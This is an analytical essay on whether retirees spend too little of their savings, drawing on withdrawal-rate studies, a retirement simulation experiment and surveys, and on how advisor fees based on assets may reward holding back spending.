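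A retiree's balance can also look healthy while she is spending it down on schedule. If her investments earn 4% above inflation and she spends the full $55,600, her statement will still show about $1 million after ten years, but in today's money she will have used up about a fifth of her savings. Studies that adjust for inflation account for this, but a retiree or advisor who looks only at the statement might not.

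Safety is a persuasive reason to spend slowly early in retirement, but it becomes weaker with time. In the same all-stock simulations, retirees whose investments had gained by the end of year five had only about a 4% chance of running out of money later. A 75-year-old whose savings have grown could therefore spend more without much danger. Morningstar finds that strategies that raise withdrawals after good years and cut them after bad ones allow a starting rate of up to 5.7%. In September 2025, a thirty-year ladder of inflation-protected government bonds, which mature one after another to fund each year's spending, would have supported a 4.5% withdrawal rate. The ladder leaves nothing at the end, which matters only to retirees who want to leave an inheritance or might live longer than thirty years.

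Retirees also have reasons to spend more cautiously than the base case suggests. It excludes fees and taxes, and expenses of 1% a year reduce the safe rate to 3.4% for a portfolio with 60% in stocks. Doubling spending in the last two years, as a rough allowance for long-term care, reduces the rate to 3.5% for someone who retires and claims Social Security at 67. The surplus isn't assured either. Morningstar separately reviewed how its advice has fared since 2022, and it gives retirees who began with the 4% rule lower odds of success.

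However, an American who reached 65 in 2019 could expect to live another 19.6 years, so most people who adopt a thirty-year plan will die before it ends. People need the surplus for safety only if they can't, or don't want to, protect themselves more cheaply with an annuity.

### What remains unexplained

*The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready for Prime Time* tests how much of the slow spending standard motives can explain by fitting three models to the savings of college-educated households. The first model has no bequest motive but includes unexpected expenses in retirement, about as large as the income shocks people face while working. Its simulated retirees still run down their wealth much faster than real retirees do.

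The second model adds the satisfaction people get from leaving money, given by α(a + k)^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ). Here a is the amount left, α is how much the person cares about leaving it, and ρ is the same as in the spending formula. The constant k makes the first dollars of a bequest less valuable, so poorer people may choose to leave nothing. This model fits the savings data best of the three, but only if the bequest motive is extremely strong. A woman certain to die within the year would set aside for her heirs 87.5% of any wealth above 43% of a year's income. With an income of $40,000 and savings of $200,000, she would leave about $160,000. The model also implies that 40-year-olds save largely for their heirs.

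Survey answers make it hard to believe that most college-educated households over 70 are saving primarily for their heirs. In the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, only 6% of them gave a most important reason for saving that fell in the "family" category, which includes weddings as well as estates. The most common answer, at 40%, was "liquidity" or "the future", followed by retirement at 27%. The question covered only the main reason, so bequests could still be a welcome second use of the money.

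Precaution might still explain the gap. The first model leaves out very large nursing home bills, and De Nardi, French and Jones matched retirees' savings without a bequest motive when they modelled medical costs in detail. *The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready for Prime Time* argues in response that retirees also spend slowly in countries with much more generous social insurance, and that the growing chance of death should eventually lead people to spend even if they fear such bills. These are reasonable objections, but the paper doesn't test them by adding the bills to its model.

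Its own solution is to assume that people value wealth for itself. In the third model, satisfaction depends on spending c and remaining wealth a, combined as c^(1−δ) × a^δ. The best fit gives wealth a weight δ of about 0.16. This model matches the data much better than the first, though less well than the one with the extreme bequest motive. The wealth term might represent the pleasure of feeling secure or a sensible reserve against unmeasured risks, but it might equally represent a saving habit that a retiree would be glad to break.

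These interpretations have opposite implications for advice. If a woman enjoys owning $900,000, an advisor who doesn't push her to spend it is serving her well. But if she is unable to stop saving, an advisor who relies on this model will treat her difficulty as a preference and recommend that she keep saving. It may be relevant that T. Rowe Price, which makes its money by managing people's savings, helped fund the software behind the paper.

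Some retirees spend less than even a cautious plan would allow. Benz writes in her WTOP column that many proudly tell her they withdraw far less than the usual 3% to 4%, because they are frugal and don't need more. Some may be saving for care or their children, and others may already have everything they want. But guarding against bad markets can't explain their choice, since the 3.9% rate already allows for that.

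## What suggests that retirees spend less than they would want to?

Evidence on whether retirees spend less than they would want to comes from experiments that simulate retirement, where researchers can calculate the best spending plan, and from what real retirees spend and say. Savings balances are weaker evidence because a retiree who withdraws 2% a year may be content or may have stopped considering what else the money could do.

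### A retirement with a known best plan

Duffy and Li (2025), in *Early Social Security Claiming and Slow Asset Decumulation*, paid people to play through a simulated retirement on a computer. Participants started at age 62 with $145,350, the median assets of American households around that age. For 40 one-year periods, they chose how much to spend and when to claim Social Security, which they had to do by 70. Their savings earned 2.7% a year. Duffy and Li took the chance of surviving each year from official life tables and reduced it slightly so that later years counted for less. The US National Science Foundation funded the work.

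Participants earned money only by spending. In a year when a participant spent c dollars, she earned 3 × (1 − e^(−(c − 14,887)/20,000)) dollars. She earned nothing for the first $14,887, about $1.18 for the next $10,000, and about $0.72 for the $10,000 after that. As in the life-cycle model, participants earned more by avoiding very lean years, and money left over at the end was worthless. Participants made decisions for all 40 years before they learned the age at which they had "died", and spending after that age didn't count. Duffy and Li could therefore see what everyone would do at 90, including those who turned out to have died at 70.

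The best plan under current Social Security rules was to claim at 68, use up the savings by about 73, and live on Social Security after that. A participant who claimed at 68 received about $22,500 a year for life and would probably not reach her 90s, so she had little reason to keep savings for them.

Duffy and Li ran the experiment with 96 students and with 90 adults aged 45 to 55, whom they recruited online. About a third of each group played under the current rules. On their first attempt, these participants departed from the best plan as follows:

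| | Students | Ages 45 to 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed Social Security too early by | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |
| Average excess savings, all ages | $27,900 | $35,700 |
| Average excess savings from age 80 | $44,300 | $76,900 |
| Left more than $1,000 at the end | 33% | 39% |
| Loss of expected earnings | 23% | 47% |

Slow spending caused only part of the lost earnings, which also include losses from claiming too early and from overspending in some years. The money left at the end is weak evidence of underspending, because the final year had less than a 1% chance of counting. The savings averages are more reliable, since Duffy and Li gave less weight to years that were less likely to count. With practice, students held about $15,000 less after age 80 on their second attempt than on their first, but that was still nearly $30,000 too much.

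The other participants played under rules resembling those in several bills Congress has considered. They received half or all of the increase for claiming later as a lump sum instead of a larger yearly benefit. In the full version, a participant who waited until 68 got $102,893 at once and $14,887 a year for life. These participants claimed no later, but they drew down their savings faster, and their average savings no longer differed reliably from the best plan. But students with the full lump sum held roughly $20,000 less than the best plan before age 80 and $12,000 more after it, and they came no closer to their best possible earnings than students under the current rules.

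Part of the difference between the groups may reflect carelessness rather than a reluctance to spend. Participants couldn't borrow, so once the best plan had used up the savings, any mistake counted as holding too much. Under the current rules, this applied from age 74 for anyone who claimed at 68. With the full lump sum, the best plan kept some savings until 84, which left more room to hold too little. The screen also started each year at the previous year's choice, which made it easy to carry on as before. Still, participants under the current rules kept some savings until 98 or 99 on average, even though they could have spent the remainder in any year.

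### What the laboratory removes

The experiment had no heirs, medical bills or houses, and nobody could cut the benefits, so bequests, saving for care costs and attachment to the home can't explain the results. Participants did face an uncertain lifespan, but the best plan already accounts for that.

Duffy and Li couldn't remove the habits that people brought to the game. A 50-year-old who has tried for decades not to touch her savings may follow the same rule in the game, where it costs her money. She may well repeat that mistake in retirement, but in real life the rule might also protect her against care bills, which the game leaves out. The stakes were also small. Students earned about $15 on average. Duffy and Li guaranteed the older group $18, and only 21 of the 90 earned a bonus, so some of them may not have tried very hard.

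To explain the results, Duffy and Li changed their model and recalculated the best plan. People who misjudge their chances of survival might claim as early as the participants did, but they would still use up their savings by 75. People who get even a little satisfaction from holding wealth would make their savings last until somewhere between 86 and 101, which is much closer to what happened. In the similar model in *The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready for Prime Time*, this satisfaction could be either a real preference or a habit. In the laboratory a habit seems more likely, because unspent savings were only numbers on a screen that would soon be worth nothing. (A wish to leave a bequest fitted the results about as well, although the participants had nobody to leave anything to.)

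Duffy and Li then compared the student participants with 287 real retirees who were single and free of disabilities. Over 17 years, the typical retiree's financial savings fell at about the same pace as the typical student's, or slightly faster. This similarity suggests that the experiment was realistic, but the retirees may have had different reasons for their behaviour, because they had care bills and often children to think about.

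### Pension money and savings

Retirees seem to spend some kinds of money more readily than others. In *Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings*, Blanchett and Finke (2025) used the Health and Retirement Study to estimate spending from each source among households with at least $100,000 in financial assets. They found that these households spend about 80% of their lifetime income (Social Security, pensions and annuities) but only about half of their wages and investment income. A 65-year-old couple spends about 2.1% of its savings a year, roughly half of what the 4% rule allows.

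Blanchett and Finke attribute the difference to mental accounting, the habit of dividing money into separate pots and treating each pot differently. A retiree may spend a $3,000 pension payment without hesitation but see a $3,000 withdrawal from her savings as a loss. Blanchett and Finke cite an experiment in which the share of people who preferred an annuity rose from 21% to 72% when researchers presented the goal of retirement savings as income instead of accumulated wealth.

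A rational retiree would also be more cautious about spending savings than pension income, because savings can run out. Blanchett and Finke accept this, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how much it explains. In March 2024, a 65-year-old couple could have used $300,000 to buy an annuity paying about $16,000 a year, rising by 2% annually. If they kept the $300,000 as savings, the 4% rule would give them $12,000. Caution about running out can therefore explain a gap of about $4,000, but a couple who withdraw 2.1% take only $6,300. The remaining $5,700 could reflect planned bequests, expected care costs, habit or error. However, this estimate depends on which withdrawal rate is safe. Blanchett and Finke cite estimates from about 2% to 8%, and at the lowest rate the couple are already spending all they safely can.

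The 2.1% is probably also too low, because Blanchett and Finke couldn't see which accounts households spent from and had to infer it by comparing households. Suppose two couples each receive $30,000 a year from Social Security. One has $200,000 in savings and spends $38,000 a year, and the other has $600,000 and spends $46,000. They are withdrawing $8,000 and $16,000, or 4% and 2.7% of their savings. But the second couple has $400,000 more and spends only $8,000 more, so this method would estimate that both couples spend 2% of their savings. It would attribute the remaining $34,000 of each couple's spending to Social Security, which is more than either couple receives.

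Some of the paper's detailed results have this problem. For couples in their late 60s with modest savings and $10,000 to $25,000 of lifetime income, estimated spending is $2 for every dollar of lifetime income and nothing from savings, which leaves the source of the second dollar unexplained. Taxes may also account for some of the wages and other income that appear to go unspent.

### Following the same people over time

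Blanchett and Finke estimate that couples could roughly double what they spend from savings by converting those savings into lifetime income. That assumes the same couple would spend more if its wealth took a different form. *Does the Form of Retirement Wealth Matter for Spending?* (Reddick, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Reddick used the same survey to study 4,136 retired and partly retired people aged 65 and over, and valued their pensions and Social Security as a lump sum by multiplying the annual income by 18. Among households with similar total resources, those with a share of guaranteed income ten percentage points higher spent nearly 7% less.

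This comparison is flawed because Reddick counted the whole household's savings and spending, but only the respondent's own Social Security and pension. A couple with two $20,000 benefits therefore appears to have half its actual guaranteed income. Because couples also spend more than single people, this makes guaranteed income seem to go with low spending. When Reddick adjusted for marriage and household size, the link became about a fifth weaker but didn't disappear.

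He then followed the same people from one survey to the next. When their guaranteed income or savings changed, their spending hardly changed. Reddick concludes that the differences between households come mostly from lasting characteristics, such as past earnings, preferences and planning habits. If so, a frugal retiree may stay frugal after buying an annuity. But his result doesn't rule out a large effect from annuities, because few retirees buy them and many of the recorded changes are probably small or due to reporting errors.

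It may seem odd that retirees spend most of their pension income, that those with pensions draw down their savings more slowly, and that households with more of their wealth in pensions spend less. An example shows how all of this can be true. Suppose two couples each have resources worth $900,000 by Reddick's method:

| | Pensions per year | Savings | Withdrawn per year | Spent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
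| First couple | $45,000 | $90,000 | $0 | $43,000 |
| Second couple | $25,000 | $450,000 | $22,500 | $47,500 |

The first couple spends 96% of its pensions and none of its savings, which is less in total than the second couple spends. Neither couple is necessarily making a mistake, because the first may already have everything it wants and the second may be paying for things it has always planned to do.

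One result from Blanchett and Finke is harder to reconcile with the finding that pensioners draw down their savings more slowly. Among couples in their late 60s with $100,000 to $500,000 in financial assets, those with more than $50,000 of lifetime income withdrew an estimated 6.0% a year from their retirement accounts, compared with 2.7% for those with $25,000 to $35,000, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. For couples in their 70s, the estimates for the highest-income group are firmer, at 9.9% and 7.5%, but they come from the same indirect method. The studies that found slower drawdown among pensioners deserve more weight because they track each household's balances, which measures drawdown more directly.

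Duffy and Li's experiment also supports this. They randomly assigned participants to the different rules, and those with the larger lifetime benefit oversaved, relative to the best plan, by more than those with the lump sum. That difference can't come from cautious people choosing jobs with pensions, although a large sum of cash may itself have encouraged spending.

### What retirees say about their own spending

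In a 2023 EBRI survey that Blanchett and Finke cite, only 7% of retirees planned to spend down their assets, while 49% planned to maintain them and 27% hoped to increase them. Most slow spending is therefore deliberate, but retirees can still choose to follow a rule that doesn't suit them.

In *Managing Retirement Spending Strategies*, Labotka, Lamas and Murphy (2026) asked 670 retirees in the United States, Britain and Australia how they decide what to withdraw. All had at least roughly the median savings for their country. Half used only what Labotka and colleagues call simple strategies: withdrawing the legal minimum, taking only interest and dividends, withdrawing enough for expected expenses, or consulting an advisor. Only 2% planned to change their approach. Fear doesn't seem to be the main reason, since 73% weren't worried about running out of money. People who expected to live longer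 or to need care didn't rely on simple strategies more than others did.

Labotka and colleagues suggest that these retirees see no reason to work out how much more they could spend, because their present way of life is already paid for. But they measured how people choose withdrawals, not whether people withdraw too little. Someone who works out her expenses and withdraws that amount may be spending exactly what she wants. Among people with advisors, 53% used only simple strategies, about the same as everyone else, but the study counted consulting an advisor as a simple strategy. The advisor may have done an elaborate calculation that the client couldn't describe. The study therefore gives no evidence that advisors encourage or discourage spending.

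More direct evidence comes from Corebridge Financial's *Only 28% of Pre-retirees and Retirees are Comfortable Drawing Down Savings*, the press release for a survey of 2,210 Americans aged 45 to 79 with at least $100,000 to invest. Among the retirees, 38% said they had spent less than they wanted to maintain the size of their nest egg. Bequests don't seem to be the main reason, since 83% had no specific inheritance goal and planned to leave whatever remained. But the 38% figure doesn't prove that these retirees underspend. Anyone who keeps to a budget sometimes spends less than they want, and the answers don't show whether people thought, on reflection, that they had been right to hold back.

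The strongest evidence against this view comes from the same survey. When Corebridge asked people to choose, 56% said they would regret running out of money while still alive, and only 6% said they would regret dying with money left over. An 88-year-old with no savings is in serious trouble, while a woman who dies with $200,000 unspent has missed some pleasures and perhaps helped her children. It is reasonable to accept a high chance of leaving money unspent to avoid a small chance of running out.

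This preference can't justify every amount of caution, though. Most people would rather wait at an airport than miss a flight, but that doesn't make it worth arriving nine hours early. Bryan Pinsky, a Corebridge executive, made a similar point to CBS News: "You can always prevent running out of money by doing nothing." The survey measured which outcome people would regret, not how much spending they would give up to avoid it.

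In a Prudential survey of 3,023 Americans aged 50 and over, conducted in July and August 2026, 86% said they did not feel free to spend their savings on things they enjoy, according to Money Talks News. Many of them probably can't afford to. AARP (2026), the membership organization for older Americans, found that 42% of people over 50 who hadn't yet retired had less than $50,000 in retirement savings. More relevant here, 61% of Prudential's respondents with $500,000 or more also held back. Some of that group are still working, though, and 70% of it either wanted to keep their savings intact or thought it better to die with money left over than to use it all up. Among all respondents, the most common reasons were worries about Social Security, inflation and care costs, all of which are real risks.

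### Who gains if people believe it

Companies that would benefit if people believed retirees underspend paid for much of this research. Corebridge and Prudential, which both sell annuities, commissioned their own surveys. The Retirement Income Institute, which published Blanchett and Finke's paper, belongs to a group that promotes lifetime income. Both men are fellows of the institute, and Blanchett also works for Prudential's investment business. Morningstar's staff carried out its study, which the company promotes to financial advisors. Reddick is a professor at the University of Texas at San Antonio and discloses no sponsor.

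A sponsor's interest can influence a survey's questions without making its results false. Corebridge asked retirees what guaranteed income would let them spend more on, and 69% chose travel. It didn't report asking what they would give up by using their savings to buy that income. MetLife, another annuity seller, has used its own 2026 survey to warn that retirees who take their savings as a lump sum are spending them faster than ever. Both companies propose annuities as the remedy, so they can profit whether people think retirees spend too slowly or too fast.

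Advisors who charge asset-based fees have the opposite incentive to annuity sellers. Duffy and Li suggest that such advisors may reinforce slow spending rather than correct it, but the experiment had no advisors, so it couldn't test this.

Among the studies without a commercial sponsor, Duffy and Li's experiment provides the best evidence for underspending, and Reddick weakens the argument that annuities would fix it. The experiment and the 38% in Corebridge's survey together make it likely that some retirees with comfortable savings spend less than they would choose on reflection. None of these studies shows how many retirees do this or how much spending they forgo.

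### Telling a mistake from a preference

A better test would start with retirees who have more than enough money for a cautious plan. Researchers could ask each retiree how much she wants to leave to others and how much she wants to keep for care, then show her how much she will probably leave at her current rate of spending. A woman who wants to leave $100,000 might learn that she is on course to leave $600,000, even if she needs a long stay in a nursing home. If she still changes nothing, she probably likes holding the money or has no use for it. If she starts spending more and is glad of it several years later, she was underspending before.

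Another test could separate mental accounting from safety. Researchers could randomly choose half of a group of retirees and set up a monthly transfer from their savings to their checking accounts, which the retirees could cancel at any time. The transfers would make nobody richer or safer, so if these retirees spent more than the rest, it would have to be because of how the money reached them. The researchers would also need to ask them later whether they were glad they had spent more, because a regular payment can tempt people to spend money they would rather have kept.

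## What does a fee on assets reward?

An advisor who charges a fee on assets earns more when a client leaves money in the account, and the amount is easy to calculate. The effect on the advisor's advice is less clear, because the advisor also loses if the client runs out of money, leaves or invests badly.

### How common the fee is

In 2024, 95.5% of advisory firms registered with the SEC offered an asset-based fee, according to InvestmentNews' *Asset-based fees remain dominant, fixed and hourly models gaining ground among RIAs* (2025). Only 17.4% relied on it alone, and most of the others combined it with fixed, hourly or performance fees. Many of these firms serve only pension funds and other institutions, but nearly 99% of firms with smaller individual clients charged on assets, according to 2019 filings analyzed in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Choice of Financial Adviser Can Dramatically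 Affect Retirement Savings*. Asset-based fees make up 72.4% of advisors' pay and commissions 23%, according to Cerulli's *More Than 72% of Financial Advisors Are Compensated by Fee-Based Models* (2025). About a third of retirees use a professional advisor, so the fee can't directly affect what the rest spend.

The average fee is 0.96% a year, according to a survey in Kiplinger's *Is Your Financial Adviser for Retirement Worth the 1% Fee?* On average, only 59% of that fee pays for managing investments. The rest covers services such as tax and estate planning, so a client who pays 1% may be getting good value.

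Most firms charge a lower rate on larger balances, so they lose less revenue when a rich client withdraws money. *Enumerating the value of financial advice in a competitive market* (Fraser, Payne and Schatzle, 2021) models a schedule of 1.2% on the first $250,000, 0.9% on the next $1.75 million and 0.6% above that. A client with $1 million pays $9,750 a year, and a $50,000 withdrawal reduces her annual fee by $450. For a client with $3 million, the same withdrawal reduces it by $300.

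### Two ways to spend a million dollars

Suppose the 70-year-old woman with $1,000,000 earns a steady 4% a year above inflation, before a flat 1% fee. She withdraws the same amount at the start of each year for 25 years. After the fee, the money left in her account grows by 3% a year:

next balance = (balance − withdrawal) × 1.03

If she withdraws $30,000 in the first year, $970,000 stays invested. The advisor earns $9,700, and she starts the second year with $999,100. If she withdraws $55,000, the advisor earns $9,450 and she starts the second year with $973,350. Here are the totals for four levels of spending, in today's money:

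| Spending per year | Total spending | Total fees | Left after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $365,000 | $2,094,000 |
| $30,000 | $750,000 | $239,000 | $967,000 |
| $55,000 | $1,375,000 | $134,000 | $28,000 |
| $80,000 | $1,225,000 | $75,000 | $0 (runs out in year 16) |

If the client spends $30,000 a year instead of $55,000, she spends $625,000 less in total and the advisor gains about $105,000, or 17 cents for each dollar she doesn't spend. Her heirs gain about $939,000.

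The example is only illustrative, since she can't know her returns or her lifespan in advance.

The advisor also waits a long time for most of the extra money. The lower spending adds $250 to the fee in the first year and a total of about $15,000 over the first ten years, but about $9,100 in the last year alone. An advisor who plans to retire soon therefore has much less to gain from the client's thrift than a firm that expects to keep her for life.

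### Other choices that shrink the fee

Retirees also take money out of their accounts for reasons other than everyday spending. Bert Whitehead, a financial planner who favours flat fees, listed several in InvestmentNews' *There are conflicts inherent in assets-under-management pricing* (2011), including paying off a mortgage, buying an annuity, giving money to children or charity, and buying a larger home or other real estate. Whitehead argues that the resulting conflicts of interest can be more serious than a stockbroker's, because they may involve much more money than a single trade.

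Suppose the woman normally withdraws $30,000 a year and makes one of these choices at the start of the first year. The cost to the advisor depends partly on whether the choice lets her withdraw less later:

| Choice | Fee lost in first year | Fee lost over 25 years, if later withdrawals stay the same | Fee lost over 25 years, if later withdrawals fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay off a $200,000 mortgage | $2,000 | $73,000 | $26,000 |
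| Buy a $300,000 annuity | $3,000 | $109,000 | $42,000 |
| Give $100,000 to her children | $1,000 | $36,000 | Not applicable |

The last column assumes that without mortgage payments she withdraws $11,150 less a year, and that the annuity pays her $16,000 a year after inflation, which she uses in place of withdrawals. Both leave more money in the account in later years, so the advisor recovers over half of the lost fees. The gift doesn't reduce her later withdrawals, so the advisor recovers none of the lost fees unless the children invest the money with the same firm.

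These figures are the same whether or not the choice is good for her. If her mortgage rate is 7% and inflation is 2.5%, the loan costs her about 4.5% a year in real terms, which is more than her investments earn after the fee, so she should probably pay it off. If the rate is 2.5%, the loan costs her almost nothing in real terms, and she may do better by keeping it. The advisor loses $2,000 in the first year either way. The advisor would lose the same amount if she sent $200,000 to a swindler, and in that case the fee gives the advisor a reason to stop her.

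The timing of spending also affects the advisor's fees. A $50,000 trip in the first year costs the advisor about $18,200 in fees over the 25 years, because the money would otherwise have stayed in the account and grown. The same trip in the last year costs the advisor $500. If the woman wants to travel while she is still healthy, she will want to spend in the early years, when it costs the advisor most.

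The fee depends on how much money the advisor manages, not on the client's total wealth. If a client moves a required minimum distribution from her IRA to another account the advisor manages, the fee hardly changes. If she sells her house and invests the proceeds with the advisor, the fee rises although she is no richer. Pew notes that asset-based fees can also encourage advisors to recommend moving money from a workplace retirement plan into an account they manage. Such a move may be bad for the client, but it isn't accumulation bias, because it doesn't mean she holds more and spends less.

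### Spending, bequests and fees

In *Retirement Income Analysis with scenario matrices*, the economist William Sharpe shows where a retired couple's savings are likely to go by dividing them into income, estate, and fees. He simulates many combinations of market returns and lifespans. For each scenario and year, he calculates what a promise of $1 in that scenario and year would cost today, multiplies that price by each payment, and adds up the results for each recipient. A promise that pays only after a boom costs little today, so the huge balances some retirees leave after good markets count for less than their size suggests.

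A simpler version works for the woman in the example. If we value each future payment using the 4% return, her $1,000,000 divides as follows:

| | Spending $30,000 a year | Spending $55,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Her spending | 49% | 89% |
| Bequest | 36% | 1% |
| Fees | 15% | 10% |

In Sharpe's simulations, a couple who start by withdrawing 4% and then keep their spending constant leave about 17% of the value to their estate, compared with 30% if they start at 3% and 9% if they start at 5%. These simulations assume costs of only 0.1% a year, as in a cheap index fund. ThinkAdvisor's *Finding a Better Retirement Income Solution* (2019) puts the present value of such costs at about 1.3%. *Present Values* (2014), a post on Sharpe's blog Retirement Income Scenarios, describes a plan with a 1% fee and withdrawals based on the required minimum distribution. The household receives roughly 70%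 of the value, and the rest goes to the estate and fees.

Sharpe objects to the 4% rule because it pays for steady spending with investments that go up and down. In a 2009 paper with Jason Scott and John Watson, he estimated that a typical version uses 10% to 20% of a retiree's initial wealth to fund surpluses she never spends. She overpays by another 2% to 4% for a pattern of spending she could buy for less. Sharpe would prefer that the advisor review planned spending at least once a year and adjust it to the portfolio's performance.

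### Finke's fiduciary argument

Michael Finke, whose work with David Blanchett found that retirees spend pension income more readily than savings, uses Sharpe's division to criticize advisors. In *Is Underspending a Fiduciary Problem?*, published in Advisor Perspectives, he writes that "unspent savings is an ignored fiduciary problem." He argues that underspending matters more than the long-debated choice between fees and commissions, because retirees probably lose more from it than from paying an advisor one way rather than the other.

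Finke reasons that a retiree can spend her savings on things she enjoys, including gifts while she is alive, or leave them to others when she dies. Most people he interviews who have more money at 75 than at 65 are proud of it, but they don't particularly want to leave it to their children. They have spent decades saving towards a target and don't like to think about death, so they keep saving. The 4% rule makes this worse for those who are lucky in the markets, because it doesn't increase their spending when their investments gain. Much of the reward for the client's investment risk then goes to her heirs and her advisor.

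An advisor could help such a client change her habits, but this takes effort and reduces the advisor's pay. Finke doubts that many would do it. His argument holds even if advisors never talk clients out of spending, because when a client is already inclined to hold on to her money, the advisor can earn the higher fee just by not raising the subject.

This is a good reason to worry about asset-based fees, but it depends on how much underspending there is, which Finke doesn't estimate. He has ties to a group that promotes lifetime income, and he favours annuities as the remedy. He acknowledges that the conflict has weakened for some annuities, because advisors can now earn a fee on them instead of losing the income.

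His use of the word "fiduciary" is reasonable even if no advisor breaks the law. The Investment Adviser Association's *Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot 2025* (2025) describes a fiduciary's duty of care, which requires advice in the client's best interest, and duty of loyalty, which forbids advisors to put their own interests first. An advisor who never asks what a client wants her money for may be giving poor advice, whatever the motive. Whether disclosure or legal duties solve the problem is a separate question.

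### The case for asset-based fees

Defenders of the fee point out that a client who runs out of money also stops paying. In the example, a client who spends $80,000 a year has nothing left by the 16th year, and the advisor earns $75,000. If the advisor persuades her to spend $55,000 instead, both are better off, because her money lasts all 25 years and the advisor earns $59,000 more.

The client and the advisor also both benefit when investments do well. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade group, says in its 2025 report that advisors who charge on assets "link their compensation to the success of their clients' investments", according to InvestmentNews. If an advisor's help raises the return by one percentage point a year for the woman who spends $55,000, she ends with about $284,000 instead of $28,000, and the advisor earns $165,000 instead of $134,000. Much of that help may be talking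 clients out of selling in a panic. Kiplinger reports that Vanguard, a large investment company, estimates a skilled advisor can add about 3% a year to returns, with up to half of this from such coaching. Vanguard has an interest in the answer, but even a much smaller benefit could exceed the fee.

The shared interest in growth has limits, though. If the market falls by 30%, the client loses $300,000 while the advisor's yearly fee drops from $10,000 to $7,000. Some advisors also charge more for managing stocks than bonds or cash. Whitehead claims that these advisors almost always put too much of their clients' money in stocks, though he offers no data. A higher balance also raises the fee, whether it comes from good investments or from the client spending less.

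Advisors also need to keep their clients. If the woman leaves at the start, the advisor loses the $134,000 she would have paid while spending $55,000 a year. A satisfied client may recommend the advisor to friends, and one new client with the same savings and spending would bring in another $134,000. That is more than the $105,000 the advisor could gain by keeping her spending down.

These are strong reasons not to pressure a client who wants to spend. But if she would otherwise stay for all 25 years, the advisor still earns more on average by holding her to $30,000, unless doing so creates at least a 44% chance that she leaves at the start. Gently encouraging her to be careful is unlikely to carry that much risk. The need to please clients also gives an advisor no reason to encourage spending by someone who is proud of her growing balance, because she may be delighted to be congratulated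 on it and annoyed to be asked why she never goes anywhere.

Commissions, the usual alternative to asset-based fees, also create conflicts of interest. Suppose an insurer pays a 3% commission on annuities. An advisor who sells the woman a $300,000 annuity earns $9,000 at once, and so has a reason to recommend it even if she needs the cash. An advisor who charges on assets would instead lose $3,000 in the first year, which is a reason to advise against the annuity even if she needs the income. Commissions on trades also encourage "churning", or trading too often, but The Pew Charitable Trusts warn that asset-based fees can lead to "reverse churn", in which the client keeps paying but the broker neglects the account. Flat and hourly fees don't depend directly on the balance, though they can create other conflicts.

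### Where the interests part

The client and the advisor both want to avoid ruin, but the fee also rewards the advisor when the client keeps more than she needs for safety. As long as her money lasts, each extra $1,000 a year that the woman spends costs the advisor about $4,200 over the 25 years, whether she needs that money for safety or can easily spare it.

Early in retirement, it may be hard to tell the difference. Morningstar's safe starting rate falls to 3.4% with costs of 1% a year, which would let the woman spend $34,000. Her plan is five years shorter than the one Morningstar tested, so she could probably spend somewhat more, but $55,000 would still be risky. Most of the $105,000 could therefore come from caution that a sensible client would want anyway.

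Suppose she spends $30,000 a year until she is 85 and still has about $983,000. Even if she now plans to live to 105, she could spend about $64,000 a year at the same return. If she does this and dies at 95, she will have spent $340,000 more over those ten years than if she had kept spending $30,000, and the advisor will have earned about $20,000 less. She will still leave about $566,000, more than twice the average cost of long-term care that Morningstar cites. Unless she expects much worse returns or wants to leave more to her heirs, she has little reason to keep her spending at $30,000, but the advisor earns more if she does.

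## Do advisors paid on assets hold back their clients' spending?

The fee gives advisors a reason to prefer that clients leave money in the account, but they may not act on it. To find out, a researcher would follow retirees with similar savings, health, pensions and families, and compare withdrawals between those whose advisors charge a percentage of assets and those whose advisors charge by the hour or a flat sum. Ideally the researcher would assign the advisors at random, because a retiree who dislikes spending may also prefer an advisor who watches over a large account.

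No published study appears to have tested whether advisors paid on assets hold back their clients' spending. Research on advisors deals mostly with what clients buy and how much risk they take. In *Financially Sound Households Use Financial Planners, Not Transactional Advisers*, Blanchett (2023) compared the investment risk, saving habits, life insurance, credit card debt and emergency savings of households that got their information from planners, from advisers who mainly handle transactions, from friends or from the internet. Households with planners made the best decisions overall, but the study did not cover how much to withdraw. The available evidence comes from withdrawals by people with and without advisors, and from related choices such as when to claim Social Security.

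### British withdrawals with and without advice

In Britain, retirees can leave their pension money invested and withdraw from it as they like, an arrangement known as drawdown. Moneyfacts' *Retirees who do not seek advice* gives yearly withdrawal rates for people who took financial advice and people who did not. The last two columns recalculate the figures without those who emptied their accounts:

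| Share of account withdrawn in the year | Advised | Not advised | Advised, still have money | Not advised, still have money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4% | 33% | 28% | 36% | 35% |
| 4% to just under 8% | 28% | 24% | 31% | 29% |
| 8% or more | 31% | 29% | 34% | 35% |
| All of it | 7% | 19% | | |

Advised retirees in Britain were much less likely than unadvised retirees to empty their accounts. But among those who kept some money invested, the two groups withdrew at almost the same rates. If advisors were strongly discouraging ordinary withdrawals, their clients should have withdrawn noticeably less.

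The comparison is rough, though, because people with larger accounts are probably more likely to pay for advice, and someone with £8,000 in an old pension may sensibly take it all at once. The figures also combine advisors who charge in different ways, so they don't isolate the effect of an asset-based fee.

### Claiming Social Security early

Americans can claim Social Security at any age from 62 to 70, and the monthly benefit is 77% higher at 70 than at 62. Someone who stops work at 62 and delays claiming usually has to live on savings in the meantime, which reduces the fee of an advisor paid a percentage of those savings.

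Suppose a woman could receive $20,000 a year in Social Security from 62 or $35,400 a year from 70. If she waits, she withdraws an extra $20,000 a year from her account for eight years, or $160,000 in total. From 70, the larger benefit lets her withdraw $15,400 a year less than if she had claimed at 62. If her investments only keep pace with inflation, her account catches up with what it would have been soon after she turns 80. By then, an advisor who charges 1% a year will have collected nearly $15,000 less in fees. If she spends the larger benefit instead of reducing her withdrawals, the account never catches up.

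David Blanchett and Jason Fichtner used the Federal Reserve's 2019 Survey of Consumer Finances to show that households with a financial advisor claim Social Security earlier on average, especially if the advisor earns commissions, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Are Advisors Giving Conflicted Social Security Advice?* (2024). Among wealthier households, those who used professionals who charge by the hour, such as accountants, claimed about two years later than those who used brokers, NBC Los Angeles reports.

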